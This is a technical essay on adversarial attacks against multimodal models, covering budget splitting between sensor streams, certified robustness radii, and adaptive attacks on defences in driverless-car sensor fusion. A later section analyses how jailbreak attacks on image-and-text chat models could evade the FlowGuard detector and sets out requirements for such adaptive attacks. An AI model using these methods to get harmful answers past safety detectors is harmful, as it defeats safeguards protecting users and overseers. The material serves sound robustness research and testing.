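The exchange rate between two kinds of perturbation can determine which defence looks better. For example, suppose defence A works up to 6 brightness levels on the camera or 10 centimetres on the LiDAR, and defence B up to 3 levels or 20 centimetres. If one level is worth 5 centimetres, A's lower limit is equivalent to 2 levels and B's is 3, so B looks better. If one level is worth 2 centimetres, the lower limits are 5 levels for A and 3 for B, so A looks better. Two surfaces would show that A is stronger against camera attacks and B against LiDAR attacks.

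Some of the work on certificates already reports results in this form. *MMCert*, by Wang and colleagues, counts changed pixels and changed audio frames separately, even though both are counts of changed elements. Delattre and colleagues argue that combining different perturbations into one norm fails to capture the joint worst case. They tested their method on a safety filter and on census records. They could certify over 30% of the census records against a numerical change of 1.9 when no categorical fields were changed, but none beyond 0.75 when two were.

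The safety-filter results from Delattre and colleagues suggest that assuming a constant rate of exchange between added tokens and image change can be badly wrong. The first added token reduced the average certified image change by only 0.23. At that rate, a certificate that allowed five tokens would cover an image change of about 2.8, but at five tokens they could certify almost nothing. These figures are limits on what they could prove, so the trade-off for real attacks might curve less, but it is unlikely to be linear.

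Designers may object that they need one number to choose a defence, since a surface doesn't rank two defences when each wins in a different region. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for image models under many attack types and strengths, uses a competitiveness ratio, which measures how close a defence comes to the accuracy of the best-performing models and combines the results into a percentage. This avoids converting between units but still requires choosing weights, because a test with ten camera budgets and two LiDAR budgets would mostly measure the camera. Averages can also hide weaknesses, since models on the leaderboard that did reasonably well on average still did much worse in the worst case.

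Surfaces also take a lot of computation. Five budgets per stream require 25 tests for two streams and 125 for three. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input to certify the full range of joint budgets, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave weaker guarantees.

Testers can avoid some of this work because the budgets are nested. An attack that succeeds with 2 levels and 10 centimetres also succeeds at every pair of larger budgets, so testers don't need to attack that input again at those budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) covers the simpler case of one type of perturbation. It divides a limited number of model queries among several attacks to estimate the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, instead of a single point.

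Designers may need a conversion rate less often than this objection implies. Adversarial training against an all-source attacker needs a budget for each stream, but no rate for converting between them. A designer with a particular attacker in mind can also read from the surface the accuracy at the largest change that attacker could make in each stream. The hard part is then finding out which streams the attacker can reach and how far they can change them.

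## Splitting one budget between streams

After a tester fixes a conversion rate, a budget-split attacker must still decide how to divide the total budget between streams. For small perturbations, this problem has an exact solution that depends on the joint limit.

### The best division for small perturbations

Close to the clean input, a model's loss changes almost linearly. Let a_m be the rise in loss when an attacker spends the full budget on stream m alone. With budgets in the ℓ2 norm,

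a_m = ε_m · ‖∇_m L‖

where ∇_m L is the gradient of the loss with respect to stream m. (With ℓ∞ budgets, the sum of the gradient's absolute values replaces its length.) A share t_m of the budget then raises the loss by a_m t_m, and the rises from different streams add up. Under the sum limit the shares total at most 1, so

a₁t₁ + … + a_M t_M ≤ a_max · (t₁ + … + t_M) ≤ a_max

where a_max is the largest of the a_m. The attacker reaches this maximum by spending everything on the stream with the largest a_m, which is just the best single-source attack, as in the earlier three-stream example.

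This also follows from geometry. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and if two sets of perturbations both stay on the safe side of a flat boundary, so does every mixture of them. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) points this out for two kinds of noise. Every sum-limited perturbation is a mixture of single-source ones, so it stays on the safe side if they all do.

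Under the square limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

a₁t₁ + … + a_M t_M ≤ √(a₁² + … + a_M²) · √(t₁² + … + t_M²) ≤ √(a₁² + … + a_M²)

The attacker reaches this bound when the shares are proportional to the a_m, so t_m = a_m / √(a₁² + … + a_M²). For the earlier gains of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, this gives the same shares as before, 0.77, 0.55 and 0.33, which lowered the margin by 0.91.

Splitting the budget does more damage here because, under the square limit, a small perturbation of a clean stream uses very little of it. Suppose the attacker has put the whole budget into stream 1 and then cuts that stream's share from 1 to 0.99. This frees 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, which is enough for a share of 0.14 in stream 2. The attacker loses 0.007 of damage and gains 0.07. Under the sum limit, the same cut would allow a share of only 0.01 in stream 2.

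The formulas also show how much a developer gains by making a model rely more evenly on its streams. In these three cases the gains always add up to 1.5:

| Gains a₁, a₂, a₃ | Single-source or sum-limited attack | Square-limited attack | All-source attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.50 |

Perfect balance divides the damage from a single-source attack by 3 and from a square-limited attack by √3, but it does not reduce the damage from an all-source attack. A defence that works by balancing the streams will therefore look best in single-source tests.

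### When splitting pays under a sum limit

The sum-limit result holds only if damage is proportional to the share of the budget spent. This is not true of the earlier model that ignores heavily altered streams. Suppose that model now discards any stream perturbed beyond half its budget, again without hurting its performance, and that the gains are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and the margin is 0.5. A single-source attack lowers the margin by at most 0.35 and fails, while spending half the budget on each of streams 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and succeeds.

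A stricter rule helps much less against the split than against the single-source attack:

| Model discards a stream perturbed beyond | Best single-source attack | Best sum-limited attack |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 70% of its budget | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

With a margin of 0.5, the model passes every single-source test if the threshold is 70% or lower. To also withstand the sum-limited attacker, it needs a threshold below a third. A threshold that low has a drawback in practice, because a real detector also makes mistakes on clean inputs.

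Discarding is an extreme case of diminishing returns. When the first part of a stream's budget does a disproportionate share of the damage, an attacker may do better by putting the rest into another stream. For example, if damage grew with the square root of the share, a quarter of the budget would do half the damage of the full budget. A sum-limited attacker would then choose shares of 59%, 30% and 11% in the three streams and lower the margin by 0.91, the same as under the square limit. If damage accelerates as the perturbation grows, the attacker should stay with one stream.

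In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that diminishing returns can determine whether robustness is possible. Their attacker mixes two types of perturbation on a single input, but in their artificial task the two types mainly affect different features, so the input is similar to two streams. The model has to recover a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which equals the label 97.7% of the time, and d weak features, with d at least 200. Each weak feature averages 2/√d times the label and is very noisy, but together they are informative.

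One attack can change the features by a total of 3 (an ℓ1 budget), which is enough to flip the strong feature. The other can change every feature by 3/√d (an ℓ∞ budget), which is too little to flip the strong feature but shifts all the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh built a classifier that adds 3 times the sign of the strong feature to a weighted sum of the weak ones. When the strong feature is right, the total averages 7 in favour of the right answer, and either attack lowers it by about 6. The classifier gets at least 65% of inputs right, even if the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each input.

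No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against a mixed attack. The attacker uses a third of the ℓ1 budget, a change of 1, to set the strong feature to zero. The attacker puts the other two-thirds of the effort into ℓ∞ noise, which shifts each weak feature by 2/√d so that its average is also zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ1 budget wastes most of it, because a change of 1 already removes all the information in the strong feature.

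The same reasoning explains their result that an attack mixing noise with rotations can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier. A small rotation sometimes does as much harm as a large one, which leaves some of the budget for noise.

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the effect on image classifiers that they had trained against both types of perturbation. To combine noise with rotation, they drew random rotations and shifts scaled to a fraction of the budget, added noise with the rest of the budget to each, and kept the most damaging result. These are the accuracies (%) on 1,000 test images:

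| Images | Types of perturbation | Attacker picks one type per image | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ℓ∞ noise, rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise, rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise, ℓ1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

They took the small drop for two kinds of noise as agreement with the linear theory, which is roughly right, but the drop isn't zero. On at least 31 images, a mixture worked where both separate attacks had failed, so either the model is not quite linear or the separate attacks missed some perturbations that would have worked.

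### Estimating the best division

A tester can search for the best division of the budget by trying many. With three streams and steps of a quarter of the budget, there are 15 divisions, including the three that give one stream the whole budget. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* describes a method that needs only one gradient computation per input.

The method perturbs the features that each encoder produces, rather than the raw pixels, sound or words. Each stream's full budget is a fixed fraction λ of the length of its feature vector x_m, so the gain from the derivation becomes

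a_m = λ · ‖∇_m L‖ · ‖x_m‖

The study therefore measures a stream's vulnerability as its gradient norm times its feature norm. It divides each stream's vulnerability by the total to get v_m, and turns the results into budget shares with a softmax:

w_m = exp(v_m / T) / (exp(v₁ / T) + … + exp(v_M / T))

A low temperature T concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable stream, and a high one spreads it evenly. The attacks in the study's main tests use T = 0.5. Since v_m lies between 0 and 1, with three streams none can receive more than e²/(e² + 2), or about 79% of the budget, even if the other two have no effect on the output. With two streams the limit is 88%.

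Most divisions are much more even than that. With gains of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the softmax gives shares of about 43%, 33% and 25%, which raise the loss by 0.535. An equal split raises it by 0.5, and putting the whole budget on stream 1 raises it by 0.7. The softmax split therefore captures less than a fifth of the improvement over an equal split that a sum-limited attacker could gain in the linear case.

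Even so, it made a clear difference for some models. The study trained HighMMT with four fast versions of adversarial training, which use one-step attacks. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random perturbation, and the others reuse information from earlier passes over the data. The study then repeated the training with each version plus VARMAT, the defence it proposes, which adds a penalty on the gradient norms of all the streams to the training loss. The table gives accuracy (%) under PGD with λ = 0.5 on CMU-MOSEI, the opinion videos mentioned earlier, and UR-FUNNY, a set of clips for detecting humour. Both datasets have video, sound and text.

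| Training method | CMU-MOSEI, equal split | CMU-MOSEI, weighted split | UR-FUNNY, equal split | UR-FUNNY, weighted split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 | 55.1 | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 | 58.7 | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 | 53.6 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| FGSM-RS with VARMAT | 68.5 | 64.9 | 56.4 | 54.0 |
| FGSM-EP with VARMAT | 68.6 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 54.5 |
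| FGSM-MEP with VARMAT | 67.5 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| FGSM-PCO with VARMAT | 65.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 58.0 |

On CMU-MOSEI, moving budget towards the vulnerable streams lowered the FGSM-PCO model's score by 8.1 points but the FGSM-RS model's by only 0.6. As a result, FGSM-PCO went from 6 points ahead under the equal split to 1.5 points behind under the weighted split. The two methods also swap ranks on UR-FUNNY. Testing with a fixed equal split can therefore lead to choosing the wrong defence, even though the total budget is the same under both splits.

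A small drop like that of FGSM-RS is hard to interpret, because the streams may be about equally vulnerable or the softmax may have moved too little of the budget. All the weighted figures are upper limits on accuracy against a sum-limited attacker, because that attacker could also have put the whole budget into one stream.

Weighted splits worked much better for testing than for training. When the training attacks used the weighted split, the FGSM-EP model's accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under equal-split PGD was 17.5%, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. The study attributes this to the shares changing from one pass to the next, which conflicts with methods that reuse earlier perturbations. That can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM-RS doesn't reuse perturbations and its accuracy also fell, from 55.8% to 35.5%.

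Because a feature budget depends on the model under test, a defence can look much better than it is. The study also tested a penalty on the full product of gradient norm and feature norm. According to the study, a model could reduce this penalty by shrinking its features towards zero. With FGSM-RS, this version had 75.8% accuracy under PGD on the features, but 7.2% when the attack was moved to the raw inputs at λ = 0.1.

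VARMAT itself does not penalise the feature norm, and it did better against attacks on raw inputs with all four training methods. But its accuracy under those attacks ranged from 9.6% with FGSM-RS to 53.7% with FGSM-PCO, although the two models are only 3 points apart under feature attacks. Good accuracy under a feature budget is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has to change a real video or recording. The raw-input attacks could push values outside their natural range, so some of them may be impossible in practice.

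An attacker can also face the problem of dividing a budget within a single image. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, gave an attacker a total budget to divide among all the pixels and capped the change at each one. The budget allowed an average change of 4/255 per pixel value, and the caps averaged 12/255, so the attacker could change about a third of the image by the maximum allowed. Like the discarding rule, a cap forces an attacker with a sum limit to spread the budget.

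Ordinary attacks spread it almost blindly. They put only 10.6 to 11.3% of the change into the tenth of the image where the clean gradient was largest. Shirian and Vadaei added a reward to the attack's objective:

reward ∝ Σ (Mᵢ − 1) · |δᵢ|

Here Mᵢ measures the importance of pixel i, judged by the clean gradient, and averages 1 over the image. The reward is positive for changes to pixels of above-average importance and negative for the rest, so it shifts the budget toward important pixels instead of encouraging more change everywhere. It raised the share of the change in the most important tenth of pixels to between 19.2 and 30.4%. When the attacker uses the whole budget, the caps allow only about 30% in those pixels.

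The guided attack beat the best ordinary attack on all ten combinations of model and image collection, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. All ten models had been hardened against attack, and the budgets and caps were identical. Shirian and Vadaei note that a specialised ℓ1 attack was still stronger in a separate comparison. Their results come from single images, but an attack that is free to divide its budget between streams may also divide it badly.

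### Robustness radii that assume a split budget

Some papers describe robustness with a single radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that could change the model's answer. For multimodal models, a single radius often implies a square-limited attacker, even when the paper never mentions splitting a budget between streams.

The certified bounds of Yang, Wei and colleagues are an example, since they treat all the inputs as one vector. For a model with two streams, their proof rests on two inequalities:

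fall in the margin ≤ η₁‖δ₁‖ + η₂‖δ₂‖ ≤ √(η₁² + η₂²) · √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖²)

As before, η_m measures how strongly a change in stream m can affect the decision. The middle expression has a separate size for each stream's change, with no assumption about how the attacker divides a budget. The right-hand expression introduces the split by replacing the two sizes with one total length.

Suppose the margin is 1, η₁ is 0.8 and η₂ is 0.6. The joint radius is then 1 / √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. It covers a change of 1 in either stream alone, or of 0.7 in both. It doesn't cover a change of 1 in both, which has a total length of 1.41 and could lower the margin by 1.4. Someone who took the radius to mean that each stream can safely change by 1 would be wrong. The guarantees for the different attackers are:

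| Attacker | Certified size of change |
|---|---|
| Changes stream 1 only | 1.25 |
| Changes stream 2 only | 1.67 |
| Divides one ℓ2 budget between the streams | 1.00 in total |
| Changes both streams, each up to the same limit | 0.71 in each |

*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the joint radius to late fusion in which each stream has its own classifier and the system takes a weighted average of the scores. Here, η_m is the weight of stream m times the fastest rate at which that stream's score margin can change. The experiments add random noise to the inputs, so they don't show how the models would perform against either kind of attacker.

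*SAGG* (2026), a paper on training with corrupted data, states its assumption openly. It gives one radius for the case where only one stream changes and another for the case where all M streams change by the same amount r. In the notation used here, the all-stream radius is

r = margin / (√M · √(η₁² + … + η_M²))

In the two-stream example this comes to 0.707, almost the same as the 0.714 from the middle expression. The formula becomes too cautious when the model relies on one stream. With η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 0, it still gives 0.707, although any change below 1 in both streams would be safe.

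A tester can avoid a joint radius by setting a separate limit for each stream, as Wang and colleagues do in *MMCert*. The bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues also allows this if the tester stops at the middle expression. Any pair of budgets is then safe as long as η₁ε₁ + η₂ε₂ is below the margin, with no need for a conversion rate between the streams. If a model combines its streams earlier, a change in the sound can also alter the evidence from the picture, so each η has to include that indirect effect.

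Yang, Wei and colleagues gave their joint attack a budget of 0.5 but their single-stream attacks a budget of 1.0, so the results are not directly comparable. On Kinetics-Sounds, their ordinary model was 64.3% accurate on clean clips, 26.8% under the joint PGD attack, 61.6% with only the video attacked and 11.0% with only the sound attacked. A joint attacker with a budget of 1.0 could use all of it on the sound, so the model's accuracy against that attacker is at most 11.0%. Their most robust model in the joint PGD test combines adversarial training with a method that evens out the model's reliance on its streams. Its accuracy was 60.2% in that test, but by the same reasoning it would be at most 46.4% against a joint attacker with a budget of 1.0.

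## Adaptive attacks on defences that compare or weight streams

An attack is adaptive if it takes the defence into account, whichever streams it alters. Someone who can reach only a car's camera may know every detail of its defence, while someone who can reach every stream may not know that there is a defence at all. Tests can therefore differ in two separate ways:

| | Attack ignores the defence | Attack targets the defence |
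|---|---|---|
| Alters one stream | The transfer attack that Yang and colleagues ran on the kitchen videos | Their main tests of the odd-one-out network |
| Alters every stream | Ready-made image and text attacks, applied together | One attack optimised over all streams, against both the model and its defence |

A defence can pass both the single-source adaptive test and the ready-made joint test but fail against an attack that is both adaptive and all-source. Suppose a video model raises an alarm whenever the picture and the sound point to different animals. On a clip of a cat, an adaptive attacker who controls only the picture can change it to "horse", but the alarm goes off because the sound still points to a cat. Two ready-made attacks might change the picture to "horse" and the sound to "dog", which also sets off the alarm. An attacker who optimises the picture and sound together against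 the alarm changes both to "horse", so the alarm does not go off.

### The agreement assumption

Defences that compare streams assume that clean streams agree with each other and outnumber the altered ones. Suppose one of a car's three streams shows a truck ahead and the other two show an empty road. An attacker may have added a fake truck to the first stream or removed a real one from the other two. The streams contain the same data in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. A defence that assumes at most one altered stream will classify the road as empty, which is dangerous if the truck is real. The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved for attacked sensors also arises because two different situations can produce identical readings.

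Raising an alarm requires fewer clean streams than recovering the right answer. If each stream is enough to tell a truck from an empty road, a single clean stream will conflict with any number of altered ones, so an alarm works until the attacker controls every stream. A majority vote recovers the right answer only if clean streams outnumber altered ones. Neither method works against an all-source attacker who can make every stream show the same false scene.

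However, this argument assumes, as Fawzi and colleagues do, that the attacker can set a stream to anything. An attacker with a small budget may be unable to change all the streams enough to make them agree on one wrong answer. In that case, comparing the streams can still help against an all-source attacker, though testing is needed to find out how much.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tests an attack that makes two sensors agree and isn't limited to a small budget. In 400 driving scenes from KITTI, the researchers added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of laser points at the same position in space. The attack succeeded against a state-of-the-art perception model in 85.5% of cases. The researchers simulated the attack's effect on the sensor data instead of building the hardware, and the success rate alone doesn't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed.

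### Odd-one-out networks with more than one altered stream

None of the odd-one-out network's k + 1 outputs means "two streams altered". With three streams, of which an attacker has altered 1 and 2, the model's four fusion operations receive:

| Output of the network | Streams that the matching operation uses | Altered streams among them |
|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 is altered | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Stream 2 is altered | 1 and 3 | 1 |
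| Stream 3 is altered | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| All streams are clean | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |

Every operation uses at least one altered stream, and the network can't reject every operation because the four probabilities add up to 1. If the altered streams agree with each other, the network may well choose the third output, which discards the only clean stream.

Adding an output for each pair of streams would not show which streams are clean, because two altered streams that agree can still look like two clean ones. Covering every case with at least one clean stream would also take seven outputs for three streams and 1,023 for ten.

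The network may use more than agreement between streams, though. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that compared the streams' separate predictions instead of their features. On the kitchen videos, it identified the altered stream in 41 to 55% of attacks, compared with 73 to 89% for the version that used features. The features evidently contain other clues, perhaps including traces of the perturbation itself. A network that detected such traces might also detect two altered streams if it had an output for that case. An adaptive attacker would then try to remove the traces too.

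With two streams, a disagreement can't identify the altered one at all. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes measuring the disagreement about an object's distance as

|d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

where d_c and d_r are the camera's and the radar's distance estimates and σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the camera gives 30 metres with an uncertainty of 2 and the radar gives 45 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the result is 15/3 = 5, whichever of them is wrong. An attack can also hide a disagreement by making one estimate less certain. If the camera's uncertainty rises to 9 metres, the result falls to 1.5.

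When two streams disagree, the study suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then distrusting the stream that differs more from the prediction. This should help against sudden changes. An attacker might get around it by changing a stream slowly, because the prediction depends on earlier fused results that the attack has already influenced.

The study also proposes giving the camera and the radar weights that add up to 1. The system can then shift weight from one to the other, but it can't lower both at once. The study leaves building and testing these designs to future work.

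### How earlier defences fared

Researchers who study attacks on images learned to distrust weak tests after repeated failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, often without making the model robust. PGD failed against these seven because it relies on those gradients. With better ways to estimate the gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

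Adaptive tests then became standard, but many were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences. The defences' developers had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks, but all thirteen were much weaker than reported.

One of the thirteen defences, designed for speech recognition, transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked the result for consistency with the beginning of the full transcript. An attack aimed only at the full transcript tends to make the two disagree. Tramèr and colleagues steered both transcriptions towards the same false sentence, and every attack fooled both the recogniser and the check. The check raised the median distortion of the recording by only about 12%, from 41 to 46 levels on a scale of 65,536.

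Another of the thirteen defences took a majority vote among three networks. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy under attack. An attack on the average of the networks' outputs reduced accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of the perturbation budget. All three networks received the same image, so one perturbation could affect every vote. The speech check had the same weakness, because both transcriptions came from one recording. Separate sensors are harder to alter together, so neither result applies directly to a car with a camera and a LiDAR.

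Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks that had stopped too early. One set of networks had a reported accuracy of 48% under ten-step attacks. A larger step size reduced it to 26%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack reduced it to zero. Yang and colleagues also used ten steps of PGD, so their odd-one-out model may be less accurate under attack than they reported, even against a single-source attacker.

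Attackers have also defeated checks on the content of a single image. Some defences raise an alarm when a detector identifies objects that don't belong together, such as a boat in a kitchen. In *ADC* (2021), attacks optimised against both the detector and such a check typically fooled the detector over 85% of the time and evaded the check over 80% of the time.

The same problem reappeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an attack that searched for new wording succeeded more than 95% of the time.

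Some consistency defences have held up better. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents CASCADE, which looks for image-caption pairs that an attacker has planted in a model's training data. Against an ordinary attack, its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random planted pair as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.987 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Three adaptive attacks, which made the planted images match their false captions better and varied the captions' wording, lowered this by at most 0.048. The paper attributes the result to CASCADE's use of a second set of features, in which the planted pairs still didn't match. CASCADE's developers ran this test themselves, and it covers altered training data, not inputs altered at the time of use.

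Independent re-tests like those of Athalye, Tramèr and Nasr have mostly covered defences for a single kind of data, perhaps because adaptive attacks take a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one could automate these attacks, but that is now less certain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break image defences, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in real research code. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

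### FlowGuard

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, describe FlowGuard, a detector for chat models that take an image and text. It runs the model three times: once with only the text, once with the image and a neutral request to describe it, and once with both. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. FlowGuard then calculates four numbers. Two measure how far the combined prediction is from the text-only and image-only predictions, and one measures how well those two agree with each other. The fourth, called synergy, measures whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain:

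S = (H_text + H_image)/2 − H_both

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the model has only two possible first tokens and gives each a 50% chance with either input alone, but 90% and 10% with both inputs. The entropies are 1, 1 and 0.47 bits, so S is +0.53. If the chances are instead 90% and 10% with either input alone and 50% each with both, S is −0.53.

Yeon and colleagues calculated these numbers for 10,000 harmless image-question pairs and trained an isolation forest on the results. This standard method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to any point isolated after only a few splits. FlowGuard blocks inputs that score above 0.5, and in their tests it blocked 2.4% of harmless inputs.

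The FlowGuard detector worked very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Universal Master Key, an attack that optimises an image and a text together, succeeded on 96.0% of one set of harmful requests without FlowGuard and on 8.7% with it. This all-source test used a coordinated attack, but not an adaptive one.

Yeon and colleagues then tested whether an attack could evade FlowGuard by making both inputs favour the same answer. For 200 harmful requests, they optimised the text and the image towards the same compliant opening words, then combined them. The attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it. Average synergy was −0.31 under attack and +0.42 for harmless inputs. They conclude that two inputs can favour the same first token while the rest of their predictions differ, and that FlowGuard detects the difference.

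The main text describes this attack as one that "co-optimizes" the two inputs, but according to the appendix, it optimised the text with the clean image and the image with the clean text. As with other separately made perturbations, the two could conflict when combined, which could make the model less certain and lower the synergy. FlowGuard may therefore have detected the lack of coordination. The attack also didn't optimise any of the three predictions that FlowGuard compares, because each stage paired an altered input with a clean one. The result for Universal Master Key shows that coordination alone isn't enough to get past FlowGuard, but neither test shows what happens when an attacker coordinates both inputs to evade the detector.

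A separate test did take the detector into account. The attacker minimised

harmful-answer loss + λ · (distance from the average harmless input)

where the distance is between FlowGuard's four numbers for the attacked input and their averages over harmless inputs. A larger λ puts more weight on looking normal.

| λ | Attack success (%) | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.82 | 0.962 |
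| 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.48 | 0.518 |

Yeon and colleagues point out that no row combines a success rate above 50% with an anomaly score below 0.5. They take this as evidence of a structural conflict, arguing that a harmful answer requires the combined prediction to move away from the text-only prediction, which is the movement FlowGuard measures. They report the same pattern for text-only, image-only and cross-modal attacks.

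The table shows that this attack had to give up some success to avoid detection, but it is weaker evidence that every attack must. An input can pass the detector without being average. If harmless values of some measure range from −2 to 2, an attack at 1.5 may look normal, but the penalty still pushes it towards 0, which can make it less successful without helping it avoid detection. The penalty also adds up four numbers with different ranges. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while the two distances from the combined prediction have no upper limit and may dominate the total.

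The averages also leave out the most important figure, the share of inputs on which the attack both gets a harmful answer and passes the detector. At λ = 1, an attacked input still looks more normal than a harmless one about 22% of the time, and some of those inputs may be among the 42.1% that succeeded. An attacker could also try several values of λ on each request and keep whichever works.

The argument for a structural conflict is most convincing when the attacker controls only the image, because the text-only prediction then stays safe and a harmful combined prediction has to differ from it. An all-source attacker can also change the text-only prediction, so the two no longer have to differ. FlowGuard's own results fit this, since text-only attacks got past it about 13 to 14% of the time, compared with 6 to 9% for attacks that used the image.

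A coordinated test would optimise the image and text together against the detector's anomaly score. If the attack's success rate stayed near 10%, the evidence that the conflict is real would be much stronger.

### Requirements for an adaptive all-source test

The attack needs one loss that covers both the task and the detector. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a consistent loss, one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. Adding the two goals together doesn't guarantee this. Let a be the margin by which the model is wrong and b the margin by which the input passes the detector, so that the attack succeeds only if both are positive. An input with a = 5 and b = −1 has a sum of 4 but fails, while an input with a = 1 and b = 1 has a sum of 2 and succeeds. The smaller of the two margins ranks these inputs correctly, so the attack can maximise that instead.

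The attack also needs a gradient, or a substitute for one, through every part of the defence. FlowGuard's isolation forest has no useful gradient because its score changes in jumps. For such parts, Athalye and colleagues run the real defence forwards and use a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well worked far worse or not at all. If a defence makes random choices, the attack should average the gradient over many of them. For text, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable and recommend searching over actual wording, so a test of an image-and-text model will usually have to combine gradients for the image with search for the text.

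The updates should alternate between streams, and each update should use the current altered versions of the other streams. Every update must also include the detector's comparison, because a change that helps the attack in one stream may otherwise create the disagreement that the detector is designed to catch.

An attack should count as successful on a given input only if the model gives a wrong or harmful answer and the detector raises no alarm. Testers also need to report how often the detector blocks clean inputs, because a detector that blocks everything would score perfectly on this measure.

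Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is too weak. For example, a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, random changes may succeed where the gradient attack fails, or a larger budget may not increase success. An attack with no budget limit should always succeed. Against a car's object detector, an unlimited all-source attacker could hide a truck by replacing every stream with a genuine recording of an empty road. The streams would agree, so comparing them could not reveal the truck. If an unlimited attack on every stream still fails, the tester should improve the attack before crediting the defence.

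## Which streams an attacker in the physical world can reach

Few attackers could replace a passing car's sensor data with a recording. An attacker outside the car has to alter the scene in front of the sensors or send light or radio waves into them. Many researchers expect such an attacker to interfere with one sensor at most, so they test their models against a single-source adversary.

### The case for a single-source attacker

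This expectation rests on four premises:

- Sensors measure different things. A camera records colour and brightness, a LiDAR times its own laser pulses, and a radar times radio waves. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so the point cloud stays almost the same.
- Each sensor needs its own attack equipment, such as a printed sticker for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR.
- Separate attacks have to line up, so that the false object appears in the same place at the same moment in every sensor's data.
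- One clean sensor is enough for the car to get the right answer.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, treat the premise that at least one source stays clean as the basic security assumption behind sensor fusion in driverless cars. If one source is clean, some possible fusion algorithm could always rely on it. That is true, but it protects a car only if the car runs that algorithm and the algorithm can identify the clean source.

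*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on driverless cars, considers an attacker who projects a false pedestrian into the camera with an infrared laser and adds matching points to the LiDAR data. The attacker needs a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away and a rough idea of how the two sensors are mounted. The projection and the added points must appear within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so a projection that drivers can't see needs a much stronger laser. *SoK* simulated the effects of this attack on the data without building the hardware, as did *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

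Published attacks also tend to target a single source. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025, of which only 7 attacked sensor fusion, and they cite just 4 that attacked several sensors in a coordinated way. But they attribute the shortage to the difficulty of the experiments, which require instrumented cars, closed tracks and safety drivers. A real attacker needs neither a closed track nor a safety driver, so the small number of published joint attacks may understate how common they would be on roads if someone had a reason to try them.

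### Accidents and attacks

When Yang and colleagues say that several modalities rarely fail together, particularly if the sensors are not coupled, they are talking about accidents rather than attackers.

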